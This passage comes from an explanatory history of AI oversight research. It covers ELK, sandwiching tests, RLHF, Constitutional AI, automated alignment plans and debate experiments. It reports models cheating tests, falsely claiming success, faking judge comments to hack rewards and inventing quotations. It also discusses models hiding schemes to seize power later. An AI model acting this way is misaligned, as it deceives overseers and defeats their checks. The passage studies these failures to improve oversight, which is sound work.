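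Christiano and colleagues turned the search for failure stories into a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it could go wrong. Their first three proposals were ways to get better training data:

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's answer |
|---|---|
| Have a person secretly tamper with the vault and then label the video truthfully | The reporter could learn to check for every trick a person might think of, and still say nothing about tricks no person would think of |
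| Use AI assistants to teach people more about the world | Teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing than training the predictor did |
| Have people adopt the model of the world that predicts best, as in imitative generalization | That model might not contain anything that people would recognize as a diamond |

### Why better-informed overseers are not enough

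The proposal to use AI assistants covers amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. Christiano and colleagues assumed that these methods work as well as anyone could hope, so that the assistants do good scientific research and honestly explain what they find. The breaker could still win, because a neural network doesn't learn the way scientists do. Training adjusts it in small steps toward whatever predicts well, whether or not anyone could explain the result. For example, it might take much less compute to train a model that predicts the shape of a protein than one that can also explain why the protein takes that shape.

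Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of computing, and that teaching people everything it has learned would take 1,000. A developer who can spare only 10 extra units can teach people more than they knew before, but they will still understand less than the predictor. A human simulator that imitates these better-informed people would correctly answer every question they can check, but would still fail to report any tampering they can't understand. Using all 1,000 units would solve the problem in this example, but would make the method uncompetitive.

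Under these assumptions, amplification makes the overseer harder to fool, but not impossible to fool. Christiano had come to think that the most serious difficulties with amplification and debate would remain even if everything else about them worked. The argument shows only that such a failure is possible. Nobody knew how much more effort it would take to explain what a model had learned than to train it, and if the difference was small, amplification might be enough.

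Christiano and colleagues also looked for ways to penalize dishonest reporters based on how they work. A direct translator needs something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, while a human simulator needs a model of how a person thinks, which ought to be more complicated. Penalizing complexity might therefore favor honesty. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, the dictionary could become more complicated than the model of a person.

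Another idea was to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors, since an honest reporter should fit only one. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to testing a Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon. If the translator produces a fluent translation, they are presumably making it up. But a dishonest reporter could learn to recognize the predictor it was trained with and give nonsense answers about any other. Christiano and colleagues had more hope for penalizing the time a reporter takes to answer, because an honest one can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they couldn't show that this would be enough.

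They expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

### The prize and what followed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas in January and February 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, divided between 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. A proposal could win without solving the problem if it overcame the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. Most proposals used approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC had counterexamples to all the main types.

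In one winning idea, a thief steals the diamond while raising a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera. The thief tries this repeatedly, raising the screen faster each time. On the ninth attempt the camera just catches the screen going up, and on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. An honest reporter describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, because nearly the same thing happened. A human simulator switches from saying the diamond is gone to saying it is safe. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. ARC answered that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would then barely change the internal state but reverse the sentence's meaning, so an honest reporter's answers could jump as well.

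ARC then turned to the reasons behind a model's predictions. If the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in the room, developers could look for cases in which it shows a diamond for some other reason. They would only have to detect that the usual explanation no longer applied, not understand the tampering. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires a mathematical account of what counts as an explanation, and ARC described the subject of its paper "Formalizing the presumption of independence" as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. A visitor wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to translate into experiments on existing models.

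### Explanations that no person reads

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center settled on a more concrete goal, which it explained in *Competing with sampling*. It wanted to estimate a neural network's average behavior more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent things go wrong at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is one in a billion billion, so nobody could run enough tests to see it happen. But someone who knows how the system works can estimate each of the three chances separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply them.

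ARC doesn't expect people to read its explanations of real networks, which might be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves. An algorithm would use the explanation to make the estimate. This differs greatly from amplification and imitative generalization, which both tried to extend what a person could understand. If finding the explanation takes as much computing as training the network, the total computing required doubles. *Competing with sampling* calls this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, but during the 2018 prize discussion Christiano had said he would be pessimistic about an overhead that large.

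The results so far concern simple cases. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described methods that use a model's internal workings to estimate the chance of rare outputs, and that beat simple random testing. ARC then moved to simpler networks, and in May 2026 its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running the network. For networks with wide layers, the estimates were more accurate than those from random testing. But these networks haven't been trained, so they contain none of the learned knowledge that ELK is about.

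ARC's plans for the later steps are much less developed. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a staff member writes that mechanistic anomaly detection has mostly been set aside for now, and that probably nobody at ARC can spell out how it would work. The same post calls the question of what to align a system to the most neglected part of the program. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) argues that an explanation of why a model performs well in training could leave out a secret plan to deceive people, because the plan may do nothing to improve that performance. In 2026, a commenter who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of the questions raised in *Obstacles*.

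Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the program depends on two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which he considers less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and acknowledges that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

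Christiano presents this work as a backup. He sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so he thinks it more likely that they could work in principle if developers apply them well enough. Much as in 2020, he expects many of them to fail once people can no longer recognize malicious behavior, even when an AI assistant points it out.

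In the comments, he explained how ARC's methods might help. Developers could ask for the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and the estimate should rise sharply if the model started trying to take over. But it might not rise if the model could take over in a way no investigation would reveal. To deal with that, he wrote, researchers would still need a way to ask about the causes of what people observe, not just about the observations.

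## The turn to language models and a more modest goal, 2021 to 2022

While Christiano was looking for a method with no plausible way to fail, other researchers began asking which methods they could get to work on existing models. Until about 2019, they had almost no access to models that could outperform people at tasks such as giving advice, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Then OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a large part of the public internet, including far more medical text than any doctor could read. Researchers could now practice supervising a system that had more information than they did, instead of only reasoning about one.

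In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that a few years earlier, it had looked as if advanced AI would come from agents trained from scratch in games, which would aim to win or survive and know little about human values. Language models, he wrote, start with a lot of information about what people want, don't pursue goals of their own by default, and had turned out to be surprisingly easy to train to behave better.

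### Practicing on existing models

In 2021, Cotra argued for working on "narrowly superhuman" models, which could outperform some group of people at some task if developers trained them well. Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3 continues text in ways that resemble its training data, so someone who describes their symptoms may get the kind of reply a stranger would post on a forum, even if the model has the information to give a better one. The challenge is for trainers who know less medicine than the model to get the best advice it can give, and to find out whether they have succeeded.

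Cotra wanted researchers to choose problems that were harder than they needed to be. A company that wants a medical chatbot would hire doctors to train it and use any shortcut that worked. Cotra wanted techniques other than making the model bigger, and they also had to work in other fields and on models 10 or 100 times larger.

The proposed test is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. In one example, the task is translation between French and English. People fluent in both languages first train one version of the model. People who speak only English then try to train another version equally well. They can split up the work, ask the model to explain itself or use other models as assistants, but they can't get any help from the fluent speakers, who return only at the end to compare the results. That comparison shows whether a method of supervision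 worked, which nobody can tell on tasks beyond human scale. Researchers could therefore use sandwiching to test amplification and debate against simpler methods.

One commenter gave an 80% chance that nobody would find a general solution to sandwiching without major conceptual progress. The commenter argued that business owners have needed lawyers for centuries, yet an owner who also knows the law still gets a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. Someone replied that an owner who could study the law for a year might do just as well, and that iterated amplification was meant to provide the equivalent of that year. The reply depends on whether people can split up the studying, which Ought's trials had left open.

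Cotra also questioned whether theorists should require a method to work under nearly the worst assumptions about how models learn. Such a method may not exist, even if another would work given how models actually learn. Yudkowsky, commenting on a draft, thought people had no chance of finding a single clean method that works at every level of ability. Cotra conceded that the proposed projects didn't directly address a model that behaves well in training so that it can seize power later. But she thought milder versions of that behavior would probably appear first, in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that researchers with practical experience would be better able to study them.

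Many more people also had the skills for this work. Cotra thought a good software engineer could retrain for it in 6 to 12 months, whereas theory seemed to require an unusual kind of talent. Christiano, who had led earlier OpenAI work on training models to summarize, considered work on language models some of the best alignment research that large numbers of people could do, though he thought theory was a better use of his own time. So researchers could move to language models without concluding that amplification had failed.

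### The first sandwiching test

Bowman and colleagues ran the first such test in 2022 at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded the year before. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the participants had only five minutes per question. The participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which had the full story but often made mistakes.

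| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four participants with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individual participants using the model, without any special protocol, closed about two fifths of the gap between the model and the experts. Some asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation so that the assistant couldn't adjust its answers to fit what it had said before, much as in cross-examination. For the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

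Help from the model also made people overconfident. On MMLU their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. When the group's combined vote reached the highest confidence on the scale, it was still wrong on 19% of the exam questions. Developers who trained another model on those answers would be teaching it mistakes that nobody had reason to recheck.

The test was also easier than the one Cotra had described. The participants didn't train the model, and they saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible on a task nobody can grade. On each of the two tasks, Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five participants, who had beaten the model without help (84% and 89%). That kept the model between the two groups but made it harder to notice cases where help is useless. Nobody had trained the assistant to mislead people, as a debater might.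 The researchers called the method a trivial baseline and didn't think it would be enough for more capable systems.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

By then, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had produced a more influential result. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to requests that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. They also ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used its scores to train GPT-3. Essentially the same method had taught a simulated robot to do backflips in 2017.

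People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of how to respond. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

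Ouyang and colleagues also measured the alignment tax. Training on people's preferences made the model worse at some standard tests. To limit the damage, they mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, which roughly doubled the time this stage took. These are the largest model's scores when it was given a few worked examples, with 100 as the maximum:

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
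|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mixture removed most of the tax in this table, but the tax was larger without the worked examples, with the model scoring 15.2 on DROP and GPT-3 scoring 27.5. Ouyang and colleagues still considered RLHF a low-tax technique. For the requests that customers sent, the tax was negative, so a developer would want to use the method even without caring about safety.

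In January 2022, OpenAI announced significant progress on the alignment problem (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). Ouyang and colleagues were more careful, acknowledging that they weren't facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be biased. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their rankings record their preferences, and on a hard enough question they may prefer a convincing wrong answer.

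### Letting a model give the feedback

RLHF needs tens of thousands of human judgments, some of which involve reading unpleasant material. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model make the judgments about harm. People supplied short lists of principles, which Anthropic called a constitution, and a few examples of how to apply them.

In the first stage, a model answers a request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers then ask it to criticize its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. They train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model produces two answers to each request, and another model chooses the better one according to a principle, such as by asking which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers train a reward model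 on these choices, and the rest works like RLHF.

The model made 182,831 comparisons about harm, which would have taken people more than 3,000 hours at a minute each. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness. In the final tests, crowdworkers found the new models less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm, and about as helpful.

This doesn't show that the model was a better judge than people. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in the final tests to prefer answers that explained a refusal over ones that dodged the question. The people who supplied the older training data had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasive answers. The older models were therefore tested on a standard they hadn't been trained for, which may explain part of the difference.

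Another finding complicates the comparison with recursive reward modeling (RRM), which relies heavily on useful criticism. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the rewritten answers were usually less harmful. The largest models did about as well when they rewrote answers without criticizing them first. They could apparently recognize an offensive answer without explaining well what was wrong with it, but that is less likely to be enough for a subtle flaw in a research proposal. In another example of Goodhart's law, models trained too much began adding stock phrases to their answers, such as telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

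InstructGPT and Constitutional AI made simple methods look competitive because they produced assistants that people liked better, at little expense and without anyone having to organize a tree of people or train an opponent. Amplification and debate might still be necessary one day, but in 2022 they would have added expense and extra work to tasks that RLHF could already handle.

But these were mostly tasks that people could judge. The manager who can't check two million lines of code could use either method to get a more polite programming assistant, and still wouldn't know whether the accounts were right. Bai and colleagues also pointed out that Constitutional AI could let developers release systems that people had observed less closely. They wrote that supervision by models works for stronger systems only if the supervising model keeps up in ability and stays aligned. Amplification was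 supposed to meet both conditions, which Bai and colleagues assumed in their experiment.

### A system just good enough to do the research

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published on August 24, 2022, set out a plan that built on this progress. OpenAI would train models with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train them to do alignment research. The goal was a system aligned well enough to help people with the rest of the alignment problem. OpenAI thought building one might not require fundamentally new ideas about alignment. Human researchers would gradually shift from producing research to reviewing the models' research.

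Leike defended the plan that December. He wrote that he used to look for a complete solution to alignment, but that researchers only needed a "minimal viable product", an automated researcher that could make faster progress than they could. Such a system could be worse than people in most fields. It would need no internet access, no long-term memory and no goals lasting months. It could even fail to mention some flaws it detected, if people had another way to find them.

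The plan depends on people being able to judge research more easily than they can do it. Besides peer review, Leike pointed to sports, where spectators can tell who is winning, and to smartphones, which are much easier to compare than to build. He also gave counterexamples, such as nutritional supplements. Shoppers can't tell whether a supplement contains what the label says, so the market is full of bad ones. A safety proposal could be more like a supplement than a smartphone, since the people who adopt it may not find out for years whether it works.

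His figure for peer review, 77% agreement between committees, is also less impressive than it sounds, because committees reject most submissions. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still have agreed on 62.5% of them.

Even so, Leike had a good answer to the claim that people can't judge alignment research. He argued that if this were true, human researchers would have the same problem, because whoever found the solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked.

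### What counted as competitive now

The plan lowered the standard that a safe method had to meet. Suppose an unrestricted model answers a question for $1 of computing, and a safer method gets an equally good answer for $10. A company selling answers can't use the safer method, because its customers will go elsewhere. But a laboratory that wants a million answers for its own safety research may be willing to pay $10 million instead of $1 million. Leike therefore wrote that the alignment tax matters less for this purpose, as long as the total cost is manageable. In 2018, Christiano had considered even a tenfold slowdown nearly hopeless, because he was thinking of systems that would have to compete throughout the economy.

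Performance also mattered less, because a safe method no longer had to work for every job people might give an AI system, or for systems of unlimited ability. Leike expected recursive reward modeling to break down at some point, but it only had to last until models were doing much of the alignment research. The failures that Christiano had imagined for far stronger systems no longer ruled a method out if the first automated researcher could help solve them.

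But if other models improve AI faster than automated safety researchers can work out how to supervise it, supervision falls further behind even if every safety result is correct. A commenter on *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* raised this concern. Leike had already partly answered it in the post, saying that once models do much of the research, a company can respond to a safety problem by giving more of its computers to alignment. That is easier than recruiting experts, but someone still has to decide to do it.

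The research would also need stricter checking than most products because it would influence how developers build the next model. Leike warned that an untrustworthy system could use that influence to gain power over people.

### Objections from MIRI and elsewhere

*A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* appeared around the start of December 2022. In it, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, disagreed with OpenAI's approach but were glad it had published a plan, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. A reply that called the plan "our approach" welcomed further criticism.

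MIRI's researchers commonly objected that any system able to do good alignment research would be too dangerous to run. To work out how an AI system might get around a safeguard, a researcher has to be good at finding unexpected routes to a goal. A system with that skill could use it against the people supervising it. If they were right, developers would have to align a dangerous planner before it could help them, so the goal would not be modest.

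Leike replied that much weaker systems could already be useful, and that experiments would show whether he was right. He gave the example of a program that proves mathematical theorems, whose proofs another program can check mechanically, so nobody has to trust the program that wrote them. AI systems have since become very good at proving theorems. But a proof helps only after someone has stated the problem precisely, and nobody knows how to do that for a question such as whether a model is secretly working against its developers.

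Yudkowsky had also argued in June 2022 that people can't make a much smarter system's plans safe by checking them, because they can't foresee everything a plan would do. Leike's plan avoids the most extreme form of this problem by starting with a system only slightly better than its reviewers at research, but the plan has to work again for each later system.

Another objection was that alignment research is mostly ordinary machine learning work, such as writing code and training models. An automated alignment researcher could therefore also make AI more powerful, which might leave its developers little time to benefit from its safety work. Leike answered that other people would automate machine learning research anyway, so safety researchers should be ready to use the same tools. He sensibly suggested starting with tasks that help alignment more than they help the rest of the field, though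 this doesn't ensure that the safety work will finish first.

Leike had less to offer on inner alignment. He thought developers might be able to deal with a model that had learned the wrong goal by continuing to evaluate it after release, noticing when it met unfamiliar situations, and retraining it. They would need a reliable way to judge the model's behavior in those situations, and the model would have to avoid doing anything irreversible before they retrained it. He listed both as problems researchers would have to solve anyway.

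### What happened to the bet

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, and its first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety.

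The team lasted less than a year, too short a time to show whether its research plan would have worked. But its early end gives less reason to hope that a company will shift its computing power to alignment research when it needs to, because this company had promised in advance to do so.

By 2026, models could do some alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues noted in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that people were choosing measures of alignment and AI agents were looking for ways to improve the scores. Agents can improve a score by trial and error, but no score shows how well the result will hold outside the test. In the early stage of automation described in the paper, people still make most of the judgments about that.

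The agents' work also needs checking. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to developers' reports cited by Bowkis and colleagues. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that could change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

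Leike expected models to help with the checking. But models could become much better at doing research without becoming better at judging it. People would then have to make the most important judgments with little help, while models produced more and more research for them to judge.

Bowkis and colleagues argued that the plan could fail even if the models aren't trying to sabotage it. The group, from the UK's AI Security Institute, included Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate. In their scenario, models and people produce a large body of research, use it to estimate how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and release that model if the estimate is low enough. The estimate could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

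One reason is that training on human approval removes only the mistakes people catch. Models may also make mistakes that no person would, such as choosing a file name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Leike had counted on the same kind of repeated correction, but here the errors might not come to light until a dangerous model had been released.

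Researchers also have to combine many results that may share the same flaw. Suppose there is an even chance that the next model is scheming, and ten studies all find no sign of it. Each study would miss a scheming model half the time but would never wrongly flag an honest one. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would make them all miss a scheming model, the chance is about 9%. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, possibly without anyone knowing which ones.

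Bowkis and colleagues didn't think the older proposals could solve this yet. Recursive reward modeling, debate and amplification all split a question into parts and combine the answers, and in most versions combining them is straightforward. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in ways that are hard to work out. Experts will also still disagree about some of the parts, though splitting the question can help if each part is easier to judge than the whole. To test new methods, they suggested giving non-experts tasks that only experts can judge reliably and measuring how much each method helps, the design Cotra had proposed in 2021.

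## Later tests of weaker overseers judging stronger models, 2022 to 2026

In Bowman's sandwiching test, people questioned a single assistant. Bowman and colleagues at New York University also studied whether people judge an answer better after reading arguments for and against it. The first results were discouraging for debate.

### Arguments that didn't help readers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues used the stories from QuALITY, reduced each question to one right and one wrong answer, and hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one or the other. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story.

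The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments did not clearly help, and a quarter of the workers surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had argued independently, so neither side had pointed out flaws in the other's case. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals. This time the judges were the 16 best of 32 candidates, and they had five minutes for each judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had arguments and rebuttals. The difference wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers increased the penalty for guessing, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made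 no difference.

These debates were short, and the writers hadn't practiced against each other as trained models would. The judges could also look things up in the story, so the arguments could help them less.

### What the judge can't see

In two later studies, the judge could not read the story and learned about it only through what the debaters quoted. These were *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Both found that debate could help, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2023 experiments it worked with skilled human debaters and not with GPT-4.

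When the judge hasn't seen the story, the honest debater may win by quoting the one sentence that settles the question. A judge who has the story could find that sentence without help, and benefits only if the debate also helps with the reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can see the passage. They infer that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence, not from checking it better. Likewise, the judge in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed.

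A debater could help the manager with two million lines of code by finding the line that mishandles leap years, but a manager who doesn't understand that line needs a different kind of help. Obfuscated arguments create this second problem, because the judge can see every step and still can't tell which one is wrong. The successes with hidden stories are therefore weak evidence against the doubts that Barnes and Christiano raised in 2020.

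Debate's measured advantage also depends on the baseline. These experiments usually compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that the researchers assign, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time. A judge who always agrees with the consultant therefore scores 50%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that Khan and colleagues found judges agreeing more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. But a real assistant usually argues for its own best answer. If that answer is right 75% of the time, debate has to score above 75% to do better than a judge who always agrees with the assistant.

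Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made both changes in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Weak language models judged stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, and in one version the consultant chose which answer to argue for. Debate had no consistent advantage over that version. Judges did better with debate when the stronger model chose the wrong answer, but worse when it chose the right one.

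In the same year, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate the QuALITY questions instead of only prompting them (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). They also tried a fairer baseline, in which the judge hears two consultants, one arguing for each answer, who don't respond to each other.

| What the judge heard | Right on easier questions | Right on harder questions |
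|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides. Having the two sides answer each other added 0.3 percentage points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones. Judges were also about as accurate after one turn of debate as after two, which is a problem for the theory because it relies on many turns.

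### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied the case that had given mixed results in 2024. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, the judge, sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is right. In the baseline, the judge sees arguments only from the proposer, which never has to defend an assigned answer.

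The researchers scored the judges out of 100, giving equal weight to right and wrong solutions so that a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debating model (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Change in the judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
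| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful mistake in training, because a model rewarded for one learns to produce more like it.

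Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two failed pairings. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that share fell to between 16% and 31%, as the judge began to treat the critic's opinion as testimony to summarize.

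This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings. Rebuttals again made no measurable difference, and essentially all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. A single critique with no reply is closer to the help that assistants give in recursive reward modeling than to the debates that Irving and colleagues described. The experiment also tested only how well judges label finished answers, and did not train any model on those labels.

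### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did train a model on a judge's verdicts, in a paper published in August 2026. They studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The model they trained, called Alice, was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and solved competition-style mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor. The judge stayed fixed during training. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

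When Alice trained alone, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and was doing so about 90% of the time less than a third of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

For the debate version, the researchers trained the same model to play a critic, Bob, who saw Alice's solution and objected to it. Bob's reward was the share of verdicts that Alice lost.

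| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| The weaker judge after hearing Bob | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers. The gain was only two percentage points, but Alice's accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. When nobody has the true answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

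Debate did well here on what researchers in 2020 called performance competitiveness, because a developer without true answers would get a better model by training with debate than with the judge alone. Training took more compute, because only half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems and the researchers had to use a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles stable.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Alice benefited from an extra turn to reply to Bob, which let her nearly match the accuracy she had reached in ordinary debate under the stronger judge. This is some of the better evidence for longer debates, since the earlier tests had found no benefit from later turns.

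The debaters' behavior was less encouraging. The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favored objecting, and late in training he rarely conceded. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote at great length and won almost every time. The researchers then limited him to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but prevented him from explaining subtle mistakes. They think models trained by debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

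They also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He improved slowly, although a separate test showed that he could learn to recognize wrong solutions. Irving and colleagues had hoped that the judge wouldn't be the main limit, but in this experiment the judge seems to have been a large part of the limit.

Wells and colleagues used a similar setup in 2026. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differed because the Wells team's model had little left to learn about its task. Both experiments used mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. A judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on questions of policy or research strategy.

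### When people defer to the model

Human judges who know that a model is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 online participants, who answered two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions so that its first answer was right on exactly three quarters of them.

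Participants scored about 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so participants would have done better by always accepting its first answer. The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, the same pattern that had appeared with language models as judges in 2024.

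A second study gave the overseers much more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes to research each question online. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and half also saw its suggestions for what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. After doing their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

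The studies also cast doubt on part of the first sandwiching result, in which people working with a model had outscored both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed that data and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to get the exam questions right. The participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy no longer beats the model alone once the model knows everything the person knows.

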